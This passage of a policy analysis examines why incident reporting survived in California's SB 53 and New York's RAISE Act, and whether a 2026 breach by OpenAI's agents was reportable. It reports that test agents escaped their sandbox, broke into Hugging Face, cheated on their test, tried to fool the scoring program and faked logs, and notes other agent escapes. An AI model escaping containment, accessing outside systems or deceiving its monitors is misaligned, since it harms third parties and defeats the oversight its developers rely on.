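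Wiener agreed to a compromise. The ordinary deadline stayed at 15 days, but a developer would have to warn a suitable authority about an imminent danger as soon as practicable and within 24 hours. New York's stricter bill therefore helped shorten California's reporting deadline, though only for emergencies.

The committee also wrote that a developer would still have 15 days to report to the Attorney General after alerting law enforcement. This is good evidence that the 24-hour alert doesn't replace the ordinary report, which the final wording leaves slightly unclear.

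The 15-day limit did not change after that, despite the coalition's second complaint in September. The final act loosened the emergency rule slightly by dropping the words "as soon as practicable". A company that could warn the police within ten minutes may now wait most of a day without breaking that rule. Opponents gained much more on scope, where legislators raised the threshold for several kinds of incident. In September the coalition thanked legislators for "meaningful improvements" to the bill as a whole.

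### The negotiation in New York

California's SB 53 was already law when Governor Hochul negotiated over the RAISE Act and its 72-hour deadline. She proposed replacing the whole bill with text nearly identical to SB 53, including its 15-day deadline, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). For a time she treated this as her best offer, but the legislators refused it.

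The final agreement gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and the duty also applies when they reasonably believe one has occurred. According to City & State New York, Hochul's 15-day version would have required a report only once an incident had definitely taken place. If so, the legislature won a reporting period that starts earlier as well as a shorter one. It also won a new oversight office with broader authority than California's, and a requirement that companies describe their safety measures in "detail".

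The sponsors gave up a great deal in the same deal:

- The original bill would have banned the release of unsafe models. The final law relies on companies' safety plans and disclosures instead.
- It would have identified the companies it covered by the cost of the computing power they used. The final law uses revenue to decide which companies have the heaviest duties, which favors well-funded start-ups and some foreign developers with low sales.
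- The maximum fines fell by 90%.
- The sponsors accepted California's narrower definition of a reportable incident.

The sources don't show that the sponsors traded any one of these for the 72 hours. It is also unclear whether companies specifically asked Hochul for 15 days. Senator Gounardes accused "tech and venture capital" of trying to write their own safety laws, but he was talking about the whole bill. His co-sponsor, Assemblymember Bores, said that some in industry had presented SB 53 as the "ceiling on AI safety". Companies that held this view would have wanted New York to copy California's deadline along with the rest of SB 53.

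Uniformity between the two states was a weak reason to choose 15 days, since a company can satisfy both with one early report. The shorter deadline also became easier to accept once fewer kinds of incidents had to be reported, because companies would rarely have to meet it.

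## Why did incident reporting survive when stronger provisions were cut?

Incident reporting is one of the few duties in SB 1047 that both California and New York later enacted. It most likely survived because it requires very little of a company until something goes wrong and never stops it from releasing a model. Every duty that both states dropped requires more before anything goes wrong, can stop a release, or both. Confidentiality and the narrow definition of an incident probably made the final terms easier to accept, but they don't explain why the idea met so little resistance in the first place.

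| Duty in SB 1047 | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Report safety incidents | Kept, with 15 days instead of 72 hours | Kept, with 72 hours |
| Write and publish a safety protocol | Kept for large frontier developers | Kept for large frontier developers |
| Assess a model's dangers before release | Large frontier developers follow their own methods and publish summaries | Same as SB 53 |
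| Protect whistleblowers | Kept, mainly for safety staff | Dropped |
| Be able to shut a model down fully | Dropped | Dropped |
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Dropped | Dropped |
| Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Dropped | Dropped |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Dropped | Dropped |
| File a signed statement of compliance every year | Dropped | Dropped |
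| Check the identity of large computing customers | Dropped | Dropped |

New York's column looks much like California's because its legislators copied most of SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. The main difference in the table is whistleblower protection, which New York's final version omits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

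Most of the surviving duties require companies to disclose something, but legislators cut some disclosure duties too. Amendments to SB 53 in July 2025 would have required developers to say whether they could still shut a model down, but not to maintain that ability. Legislators had removed that provision by September. They also removed a requirement for audits from 2030, even though audits only produce information.

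Both laws retain a trace of the duty of care in a finding that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A finding explains why a legislature acted but imposes no duty on anyone.

### What the veto message objected to

Newsom (2024) made three main objections to the bill in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. It ignored how people would use a model, so strict standards would apply even to basic functions. And it was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

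In his message, Newsom doesn't mention incident reporting, audits, the shutdown requirement or the ban on unsafe releases. He refers only to "certain safeguards and policies" and to the Board of Frontier Models, a new state body that would have overseen the field. His silence on reporting therefore doesn't show that he approved of it, or set it apart from the duties that legislators later dropped.

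SB 53 also did little about the first two objections. It still covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it applies whether the model is used by a hospital or a game studio. Newsom signed it anyway, exactly a year after the veto. Either he had changed his mind about thresholds or they mattered less to him than his veto message suggested.

The third objection does help explain why incident reporting survived. Newsom wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and incident reports are a way to collect evidence. He would have found it awkward to reject a reporting requirement after vetoing the earlier bill for lack of evidence.

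Incident reporting only partly fits Newsom's request for an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of where AI abilities were heading, because reports of injuries mostly describe the past. Reports of a model first reaching a dangerous-capability threshold would have fit his request much better, but legislators dropped that category in 2025.

### What the California Report recommended

In the report that Newsom commissioned after the veto, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill, but they argued in detail for what they called adverse-event reporting, a term from medicine.

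They expected incident reporting to have four benefits. Regulators could learn of new dangers without having to list every possible harm in advance. Companies could fix a shared flaw before it caused an expensive accident. Government and industry would have a standard way to respond together. The cost would be low, because a company has nothing to file until an incident occurs. They also described reporting as a starting point for regulation that need not lead to further requirements, which would appeal to a legislature unsure what to require.

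Existing reporting systems shaped the details of Bommasani and colleagues' recommendations. NASA runs a reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration that keeps pilots' and other aviation workers' reports confidential. The federal cybersecurity agency takes both voluntary and compulsory reports through one portal. California has widened its data-breach law several times as new threats appeared. Other systems began with criteria so broad that trivial reports buried the important ones. The researchers concluded that a state should start with a small, well-defined set of harms and revise it as reports came in.

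| Suggestion in the California Report | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Require developers to report, and let users report too | Adopted |
| Start with a narrow set of harms | Adopted |
| Review the criteria often, and consider letting an agency widen them | No such review or power |
| Allow confidential reports | Adopted |
| Share reports with agencies that have relevant expertise | Allowed within state and federal government, but not required |
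| Consider sharing anonymized findings with other developers | No express provision |
| Encourage reporting through safe harbors or other incentives | Not adopted |
| Ask for more documents when an incident is more severe | Not adopted; one short form covers every incident |

SB 53 departs most from the report in the second and third rows. The report paired narrow initial criteria with a way to widen them later, and SB 53 adopted only the narrow criteria. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Nobody has a duty to review the definition of a critical safety incident. If OES finds that this definition misses most of what matters, the legislature will have to pass another bill to change it.

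Senator Wiener used the report to promote SB 53. In his press release, he described the bill as drawing on the working group's recommendations and gave "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" as examples of what companies would report. He did not mention that someone must usually be hurt before a company has to report an incident.

The report's support must have helped, since Newsom had commissioned it, but it can't be the whole explanation. Bommasani and colleagues also called independent risk assessment essential, and legislators still removed the audits. The report advised against using general measures of company size to decide whom to regulate, but SB 53 uses revenue. Legislators evidently felt free to ignore the experts where opponents objected strongly enough.

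### Which developers accepted the duty

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, including its 15-day reporting rule, on September 8. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025).

Anthropic gave two reasons that bear on why reporting survived. It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It also worried that competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs, which a rule binding all of them would prevent. This second reason reflects self-interest as much as safety, because a company that already discloses a lot gains when its rivals have to as well. Anthropic suggested improvements to the bill's computing threshold, the detail companies give about their tests, and regulators' power to update the rules, but it didn't ask for any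 change to incident reporting.

Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after legislators narrowed the definition of an incident in amendments dated September 5, so the endorsement doesn't show whether the company would have accepted the broader July definition. Its statement doesn't address the question.

OpenAI instead asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. It made this request in a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). The letter doesn't mention SB 53 or incident reporting.

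The two options would have affected reporting very differently. The EU code requires companies to report serious incidents, including thefts of model weights that hurt nobody. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* states that the company signed the code, so OpenAI had accepted a broader reporting duty in Europe than the one California was about to enact. But the letter describes OpenAI's federal agreement as a commitment to test models for abilities that matter to national security. If California had accepted agreements like that, a company could apparently have skipped the state's incident reports without having to file any with the federal government.

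In the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the registered supporters, and there were none among the opponents. The absence of opposition is weak evidence that developers accepted the bill, because a company can oppose a bill through its trade association.

### The federal-equivalence clause

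SB 53 lets a developer meet its state reporting duty by following a federal standard instead. According to the text on CounselStack, OES first adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must deal with critical safety incidents, have requirements at least substantially equivalent to California's, and be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer then declares to OES that it will follow the federal standard, and California treats the developer as compliant for as long as it does.

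If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates SB 53. This applies even to guidance documents, which are usually not binding. Once a developer has chosen to follow one, California could fine it for ignoring advice that the federal government cannot enforce. The developer can withdraw its declaration and return to the ordinary state rules, and OES must cancel the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

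Singer and Phillips-Robins describe the clause as a novel way to avoid duplicate work if federal requirements emerge. It gave companies no immediate relief because Congress had not created any such requirements when Newsom signed the act. The states' different deadlines could also limit its use later. A federal rule that gave companies 10 days to report would be stricter than California's 15 days but looser than New York's 72 hours, so a company might be able to rely on it only in California.

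The clause appears in the committee's September summary of the bill's reporting duties but not in its July summary. OpenAI's letter came between the two, on August 11, so legislators may have added the clause partly in response. If so, they gave OpenAI much less than it wanted. The clause accepts only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents, so neither the EU code nor a testing agreement can qualify. It also covers only SB 53's incident-reporting section, while OpenAI had asked for recognition across all the state's requirements.

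### Which explanation fits best?

A good explanation has to show why legislators kept incident reporting but cut stronger provisions. Several popular explanations show why reporting is reasonable, but would apply equally well to a provision that legislators cut.

Precedent alone probably doesn't explain why incident reporting survived when SB 1047's ban on unsafe releases was cut. Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity all have incident reporting, which made the idea familiar and easy to defend. But regulators also certify aircraft before they carry passengers and approve drugs before anyone can sell them. Those rules are at least as well established as incident reporting and much more like the release ban, so precedent should have given the ban a good chance too.

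Earlier voluntary commitments help explain why safety frameworks survived, but they are a weaker explanation for why reporting did. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* recounts that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. SB 53 made that practice law for the largest developers. But publishing a safety plan is very different from telling the state that the plan failed. The companies also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own limits, yet legislators dropped the release ban, which resembles that promise.

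Legislators might well have kept the incident-reporting duty without the confidentiality protections or the federal-equivalence clause. These addressed real fears about leaked secrets and duplicate filings, and probably made the final bill more comfortable for companies. But SB 1047 had no equivalence clause and no specific records exemption for incident reports, yet its opponents barely mentioned reporting. SB 53's safety frameworks also survived without an equivalence clause, even though companies have to publish them.

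The narrow definition of an incident is a more plausible explanation, because a company that expects to file nothing for years has little reason to fight a filing requirement. Singer and Phillips-Robins call the definition a "high bar" and note that it lowers the burden on companies but may leave governments with less information. A year later, *Trust but Verify* still listed getting the government enough information on serious incidents as one of California's unfinished tasks.

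The timing suggests that the narrower definition of an incident does not explain why the reporting duty survived. SB 1047 defined incidents much more broadly, and its opponents objected to other provisions. In July 2025 the Assembly committee passed SB 53 by 10 votes to 0 while the bill still covered the theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt. Legislators narrowed the definition only after that vote.

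But opponents' silence about incident reporting in 2024 may not have meant that they accepted it. They had stronger objections to other parts of SB 1047, including penalties of up to 30% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model. Once SB 53 had dropped most of those provisions, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies turned to the reporting deadline and its triggers. This would be expected if companies had disliked the reporting duty all along but had more urgent complaints. Nobody can know whether Newsom would have signed a bill with the broader July definition.

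The explanation that best fits the whole pattern is that incident reporting costs companies little and leaves them in control of releases. A shutdown system takes engineering work before training starts. Audits and compliance statements cost money every year, and cloud companies have to pay for checks on each large customer. A duty of care exposes a company to lawsuits, and a release ban can keep a product off the market. A company avoids nearly all the cost of reporting unless it has an incident, and even then it can keep selling the model after it files.

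Incident reporting was the easiest duty to keep because it cost little, but it was not the only duty that could pass. Once reporting was in place elsewhere, Illinois passed a 2026 act that requires costlier outside audits as well as incident reports.

SB 53's new duties drew some opposition, as votes on the whole bill show. The Senate first passed the bill 37 to 0, when it dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After legislators added the transparency and reporting duties, the final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan. The eight senators who voted no may have objected to the safety frameworks or the fines, so the vote can't show what they thought of incident reporting.

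### Agreement on the principle, dispute over the terms

Incident reporting was controversial, most clearly in New York, where Governor Hochul and the legislature fought over whether companies would have 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident. According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless she could replace its text with California's.

Even the New York governor's preferred text contained a reporting duty. A veto would have blocked the reporting duty along with the rest of the bill, but neither side seems to have proposed a law without one. They disagreed about how soon a company must report an incident and how sure it must be before reporting.

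Her signing memo, quoted by DWT, shows how detailed the bargaining became. The memo describes a 72-hour deadline that starts with a company's "determination" that an incident has occurred. The final act added the earlier trigger of reasonable belief. The memo also allows a developer reporting on a model modified by an unaffiliated company to describe the limits of its own knowledge. The developer must still file, but this allowance meets an objection that California's business groups had raised against SB 53.

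California legislators also kept the reporting duty in SB 53 after adding it in July 2025, but within two months they had changed who would receive the reports, changed the penalties, and narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. Little opposition to reporting in principle can therefore coexist with a hard fight over what companies would have to report.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

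The most useful test would be how companies respond to a bill that broadens the definition of a reportable incident but keeps the same short form. Suppose a bill made the theft of model weights reportable even if nobody was hurt. Each report would take no more work to write than it does now. If companies had accepted reporting because it took little work and didn't restrict releases, they should mostly tolerate the change. If they had accepted it because they expected to file almost nothing, they should oppose it.

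A bill that kept today's definition but required frequent updates and answers to officials' questions would test the opposite case. Companies would object if they cared about the cost, but would have little reason to if they expected no incidents.

Letters and drafts from the summer of 2025 would also help, particularly any exchanged between the committee's July 16 hearing and the September 5 amendments. They could show whether companies made the narrower definition a condition of their support or legislators offered it to avoid another veto. The explanation based on voluntary practice would be stronger if records showed that companies told governments about serious incidents before any law required it.

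OES's first yearly summary will be less informative. A count of zero could result from a very narrow definition, a year without serious incidents, or companies' failure to report.

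## Did the laws capture the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach of 2026?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Of the state reporting laws, only California's SB 53 was in force. The next month, a California official told legislators that the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold. He was almost certainly right about three of SB 53's four incident categories. Whether the breach met the fourth, deception, is arguable, and became more so when investigators published new evidence sixteen days after he spoke.

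### What happened, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block attacks, as Arnold and Llerena describe, and kept the models in an isolated environment with no internet access. Without being told to, the models got onto the internet and looked for the answers to their test, which they guessed Hugging Face might hold. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI made widely available on July 9, also took part (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*).

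Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task with little human direction.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents, the earliest irregular sign in OpenAI's timeline |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board and some forbidden internet access |
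| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service |
| July 9 | An agent breaks into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud company |
| July 10–12 | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a breach by an autonomous AI agent |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
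| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| August 26 | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish separate reports |

The loss was modest for an attack that involved about 700 agents. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI and studied events from June 26 to July 13. They say OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it.

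But the investigators had agreed not to examine some questions. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, these included how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, and how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. These limits make a reporting law harder to apply, because its deadline depends on what the company knew and when. The investigators' dates also leave out the late-May observation and the July 19 alert, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account for the dates that matter most here.

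### What California officials said

The Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the breach on August 10. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told the committee that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

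That is true, but it doesn't explain why this breach didn't have to be reported, and the agency's quoted statements don't identify the condition it failed to meet. Few people would want a report every time someone at an AI company clicks on a bad link, but an attack that a company's own models planned and carried out against another business is much closer to what legislators had in mind when they wrote about risks from frontier models.

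At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met SB 53's thresholds for a report when the law passed. She also said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether companies have had nothing to report or have failed to report something.

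A spokesperson for Governor Newsom's office defended the law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only weakly true for incident reporting, because the act's yearly review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

### The breach under SB 53's four categories

Two categories, one for access to a model's weights and the other for loss of control, require a death or injury. No public account of the breach mentions a physical injury, so neither applies.

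This result is strange for loss of control, since the phrase describes the event so well. OpenAI wrote that it took the breach as a warning that "loss-of-control incidents" were now possible. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have counted a loss of control that damaged property. Stolen credentials and copied data may or may not amount to property damage, but OpenAI would at least have had to consider the question under that draft.

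The breach fell far short of the casualties or damage that the strict reading of the catastrophic-risk category requires, so Arnold and Llerena set that category aside.

The loose reading, under which any harm counts if it comes from the right kind of event, gives the state a slightly stronger case. The models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk lists both. Hugging Face suffered some harm. The state would still have to show a foreseeable and material risk of $1 billion in damage. By OpenAI's account, the agents had collected passwords and keys for Hugging Face's databases, code repositories and cloud services. A malicious intruder with that access might have tampered with files that thousands of companies download, but these agents were trying to get the answers to a test. The state's argument has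 some basis but seems too weak to support a fine.

That leaves deception, which requires no harm but has five conditions.

*Deceptive techniques.* Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything, that the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The August findings remove much of this doubt. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the outside investigation, writes that the agents worked out how to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. Mission Local says the agents faked parts of their activity logs.

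The "against the developer" condition seems to hold because the test, the scoring and the logs were OpenAI's. Hugging Face was the most visible victim, but what the agents did to it isn't relevant to this condition.

The deception must have been meant *to subvert controls or monitoring*. OpenAI could say that a scoring program is neither, since it only measures how well a model did. But OpenAI explains that it runs these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. A model that fakes its results interferes with that decision, which is a good reason to treat the scoring as monitoring. OpenAI also found that its version of the scoring program didn't include the check the agents were trying to beat, so their deception could not have improved their scores. This probably makes no legal difference, because the condition depends on the purpose of the deception, not its success.

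*Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior.* KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a specific task, not to elicit this deception. Their reading is better because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and a test can measure hacking without inviting the model to falsify its results. An earlier episode that KQED describes comes closer to the exclusion, because a researcher asked Anthropic's Mythos, then still in development, to escape from a closed environment and send a message.

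Arnold and Llerena consider *materially increased catastrophic risk* the hardest condition to meet. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and they see it as far from a mass-casualty event. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious, so greater hacking ability can't meet the condition by itself.

OpenAI's own public statements, however, make it awkward for the company to tell the state that the risk of catastrophe has not materially increased. Its first disclosure called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026), and in August it wrote that agents could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. OpenAI could answer that its released products are safer. In a later test, it found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could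 reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That result supports its case on the risk to customers, but the law also covers a company's internal use of its models, and the breach happened during internal use.

The first four conditions probably hold, but reasonable people could disagree about the fifth. OES could have concluded that a report was due, but OpenAI could in good faith have declined to file one, and the state would have had trouble proving it wrong. Under the July 2025 draft, which lacked the fifth condition, the faked logs would probably have been enough to require a report.

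Peter Wallich, a former UK government AI policy adviser, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation is "fundamentally limited" because it doesn't cover models in use inside the companies that build them. SB 53 does cover those models, and its reporting form includes a question about internal use. This event fell outside the reporting requirement because SB 53 requires either an injury or a judgment about catastrophic risk.

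### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, because the bill had "multiple state pathways" that could trigger it. He wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said this, but his claim holds up fairly well.

SB 1047 listed several kinds of event, and the breach fits two of them fairly well. The models acted autonomously in a way no user had requested, and technical controls failed critically. It is harder to show that the breach met the condition that the event "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm".

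Hugging Face probably isn't critical infrastructure, so the bill's cyberattack category fits poorly. But critical harm also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. This category fits better. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would likely violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

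SB 1047 required the event to raise the risk, not merely reveal it, and the Hugging Face breach probably did. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator-level access, or something close to it, in several groups of Hugging Face's servers. While they had that access, very large damage was more likely than it had been a week earlier. OpenAI's best reply would be that the agents were "hyperfocused" on their test, as it said in July, and were not trying to cause damage. That would make the increase in risk small, but the bill set no minimum, so a small increase would be enough if the state could demonstrate it.

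Wiener is therefore probably right, although the bill's wording would have let OpenAI argue otherwise. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered the breach about as easily, because it required only evidence of an increased risk. The final version uses California's definition and wouldn't have covered the breach even if it had been in force.

SB 1047's preventive requirements would have been more useful than an incident report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state start on mandatory audits and require companies to take extra measures against loss of control. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it was not running its usual monitors on these tests, and an audit might have found this. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before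 the models broke into Hugging Face.

### Reportable in Europe

OpenAI disclosed the breach to the European AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be.

The European duty also depends on a list of harms, but the list is broader than SB 53's. For example, it includes serious harm to property without setting a dollar threshold. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it, Article 55 requires companies to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". The short form required by the American laws doesn't cover corrective measures. OpenAI could have reported that it had restricted the research model and paused training runs.

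The EU's AI Act may not cover the breach. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October, but that lawyers disputed how far the act reached. One likely difficulty is that the act mostly governs models that companies put on the European market, and the main model in this breach was a private prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack may make coverage easier to establish than it would be for an incident that involved only an unreleased model.

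OpenAI handled a separate incident, known as "RubyGems", differently. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on it, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. The EU AI Act doesn't make entirely clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. The word "serious" lets the act cover more events than SB 53 does, but it leaves companies to judge which harms are serious enough. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the dispute as the first enforcement test for the EU's rules. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

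### Would a shorter deadline have helped?

If the breach wasn't reportable, shortening California's deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would not have required OpenAI to report it. The 24-hour deadline for emergencies would not have applied either, because nobody was in physical danger.

If the law had covered the breach, the reporting deadline would have depended on when OpenAI discovered it or had good reason to believe it had happened. The table gives four possible starting points.

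| Clock starts | Report due after 72 hours | Report due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| July 5, when OpenAI opened a security incident | July 8 | July 20 |
| July 19, when its security alert went off | July 22 | August 3 |
| July 20, when it made the link to Hugging Face | July 23 | August 4 |
| August 26, the latest date it could have known of the log tampering | August 29 | September 10 |

The reporting deadline for the attack on Hugging Face most naturally runs from July 20. Before then, OpenAI had a suspicious alert but had not connected it to a breach at another company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, gives a slightly different account. It states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August report describes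 its own alert before its contact with Hugging Face. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring but would probably move the deadline by only a few days.

OpenAI told the public about the July attack on July 21, one day after it made the link. That was sooner than any of these laws would have required, whether within 72 hours or 15 days. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, would have given it until July 25 if the breach counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

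A deception report could have been due later, because the deadline would be counted only from when OpenAI had evidence of the deception. That might have been July 20 or several weeks afterward. OpenAI hasn't said when it first knew about the logs.

The choice between New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline could have made a practical difference only if the clock had started with the earlier signs on July 5. New York's deadline would then have fallen on July 8, which OpenAI says was the day before an agent first broke into another company's system. California's would have fallen on July 20, after the attack was over. But a law would need a much wider scope than either of these to cover what OpenAI's responders knew on July 5, which was that an internal service had failed and some credentials were exposed. Even SB 1047 might not have treated that as an increased risk of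 critical harm.

The leaders who handled the July 5 incident might have judged it differently if they had known what another team saw in late May. OpenAI says they didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. A court would probably have attributed the May team's knowledge to the company, so a law that covered those events could have started the reporting period then. Under either deadline, the report would have been due by mid-June, weeks before the attack.

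It seems unlikely that OES could have prevented the attack with a four-item form. The reporting requirement would more likely have helped inside OpenAI, where someone would have had to decide whether the May observation was reportable and might have passed it on to the people who needed it in July.

Arnold and Llerena want a much broader duty but don't ask for a faster one. They think deadlines for events like this breach could be more relaxed so that a company can concentrate on containing the problem, with a simple notice first where speed matters. They wanted detail, and their list of unanswered questions in July included how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether it had seen anything similar before. The second question isn't on SB 53's form. The public learned on August 26, five weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure, that the answer was yes.

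### The other incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face breach was the most serious in a series of incidents. On July 20, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Mission Local reports that Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, and that models at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' working systems.

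Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September, and wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it found no attempt at concealment in them. If so, they do not meet the first condition of SB 53's deception category and are easier to exclude than the Hugging Face breach. Google confirmed a similar case in September, The Indian Express reported.

Mission Local concludes that SB 53 didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta and German incidents, and it mentions no report to any state about them. A company could have filed a report voluntarily without the public knowing.

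The public list is almost certainly incomplete. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told California investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Most of the more than 80 incidents may have been trivial, but nobody outside the company can tell because, the Attorney General alleges, OpenAI refused to give him detailed information about them.

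That number came from an investigation that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, nine months after SB 53 took effect. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, so even a legal power much stronger than any OES has yielded little beyond a total.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which lets officials act against something that endangers a whole community. The caption doesn't cite SB 53. The Attorney General's press release on the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), describes the same two claims and doesn't mention SB 53 either.

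In September, Bonta's office said that it was working to hold frontier developers accountable "under SB 53 and California's existing consumer protection laws". He hasn't explained why he chose the older laws for this case, but it is probably because they require him to prove less. To claim that OpenAI failed to report the breach, he would have to prove that it was reportable, after a state official had told legislators that it wasn't. The nuisance claim requires no injury and no finding about catastrophic risk. He argues that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it had not properly secured, and that it misled people about its precautions.

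Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. A court would have to find 400 violations by one defendant to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. But Bonta also wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, while SB 53 provides only for fines.

SB 53 could still become relevant. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so the state can generally use it to sue over violations of other statutes. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. If evidence shows that those policies were part of its framework, this requirement would be a more promising basis for a claim than the reporting duty.

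## How would later proposals change the scope and the deadlines?

Two federal bills introduced in 2026 would make developers report many incidents in which nobody is hurt. The FRONTIER Act would set the same 72-hour deadline as New York's law but remove the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven days and cover much more, including near misses. Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026, and both will lapse unless it passes them before its term ends in early January.

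### The federal bills and their status

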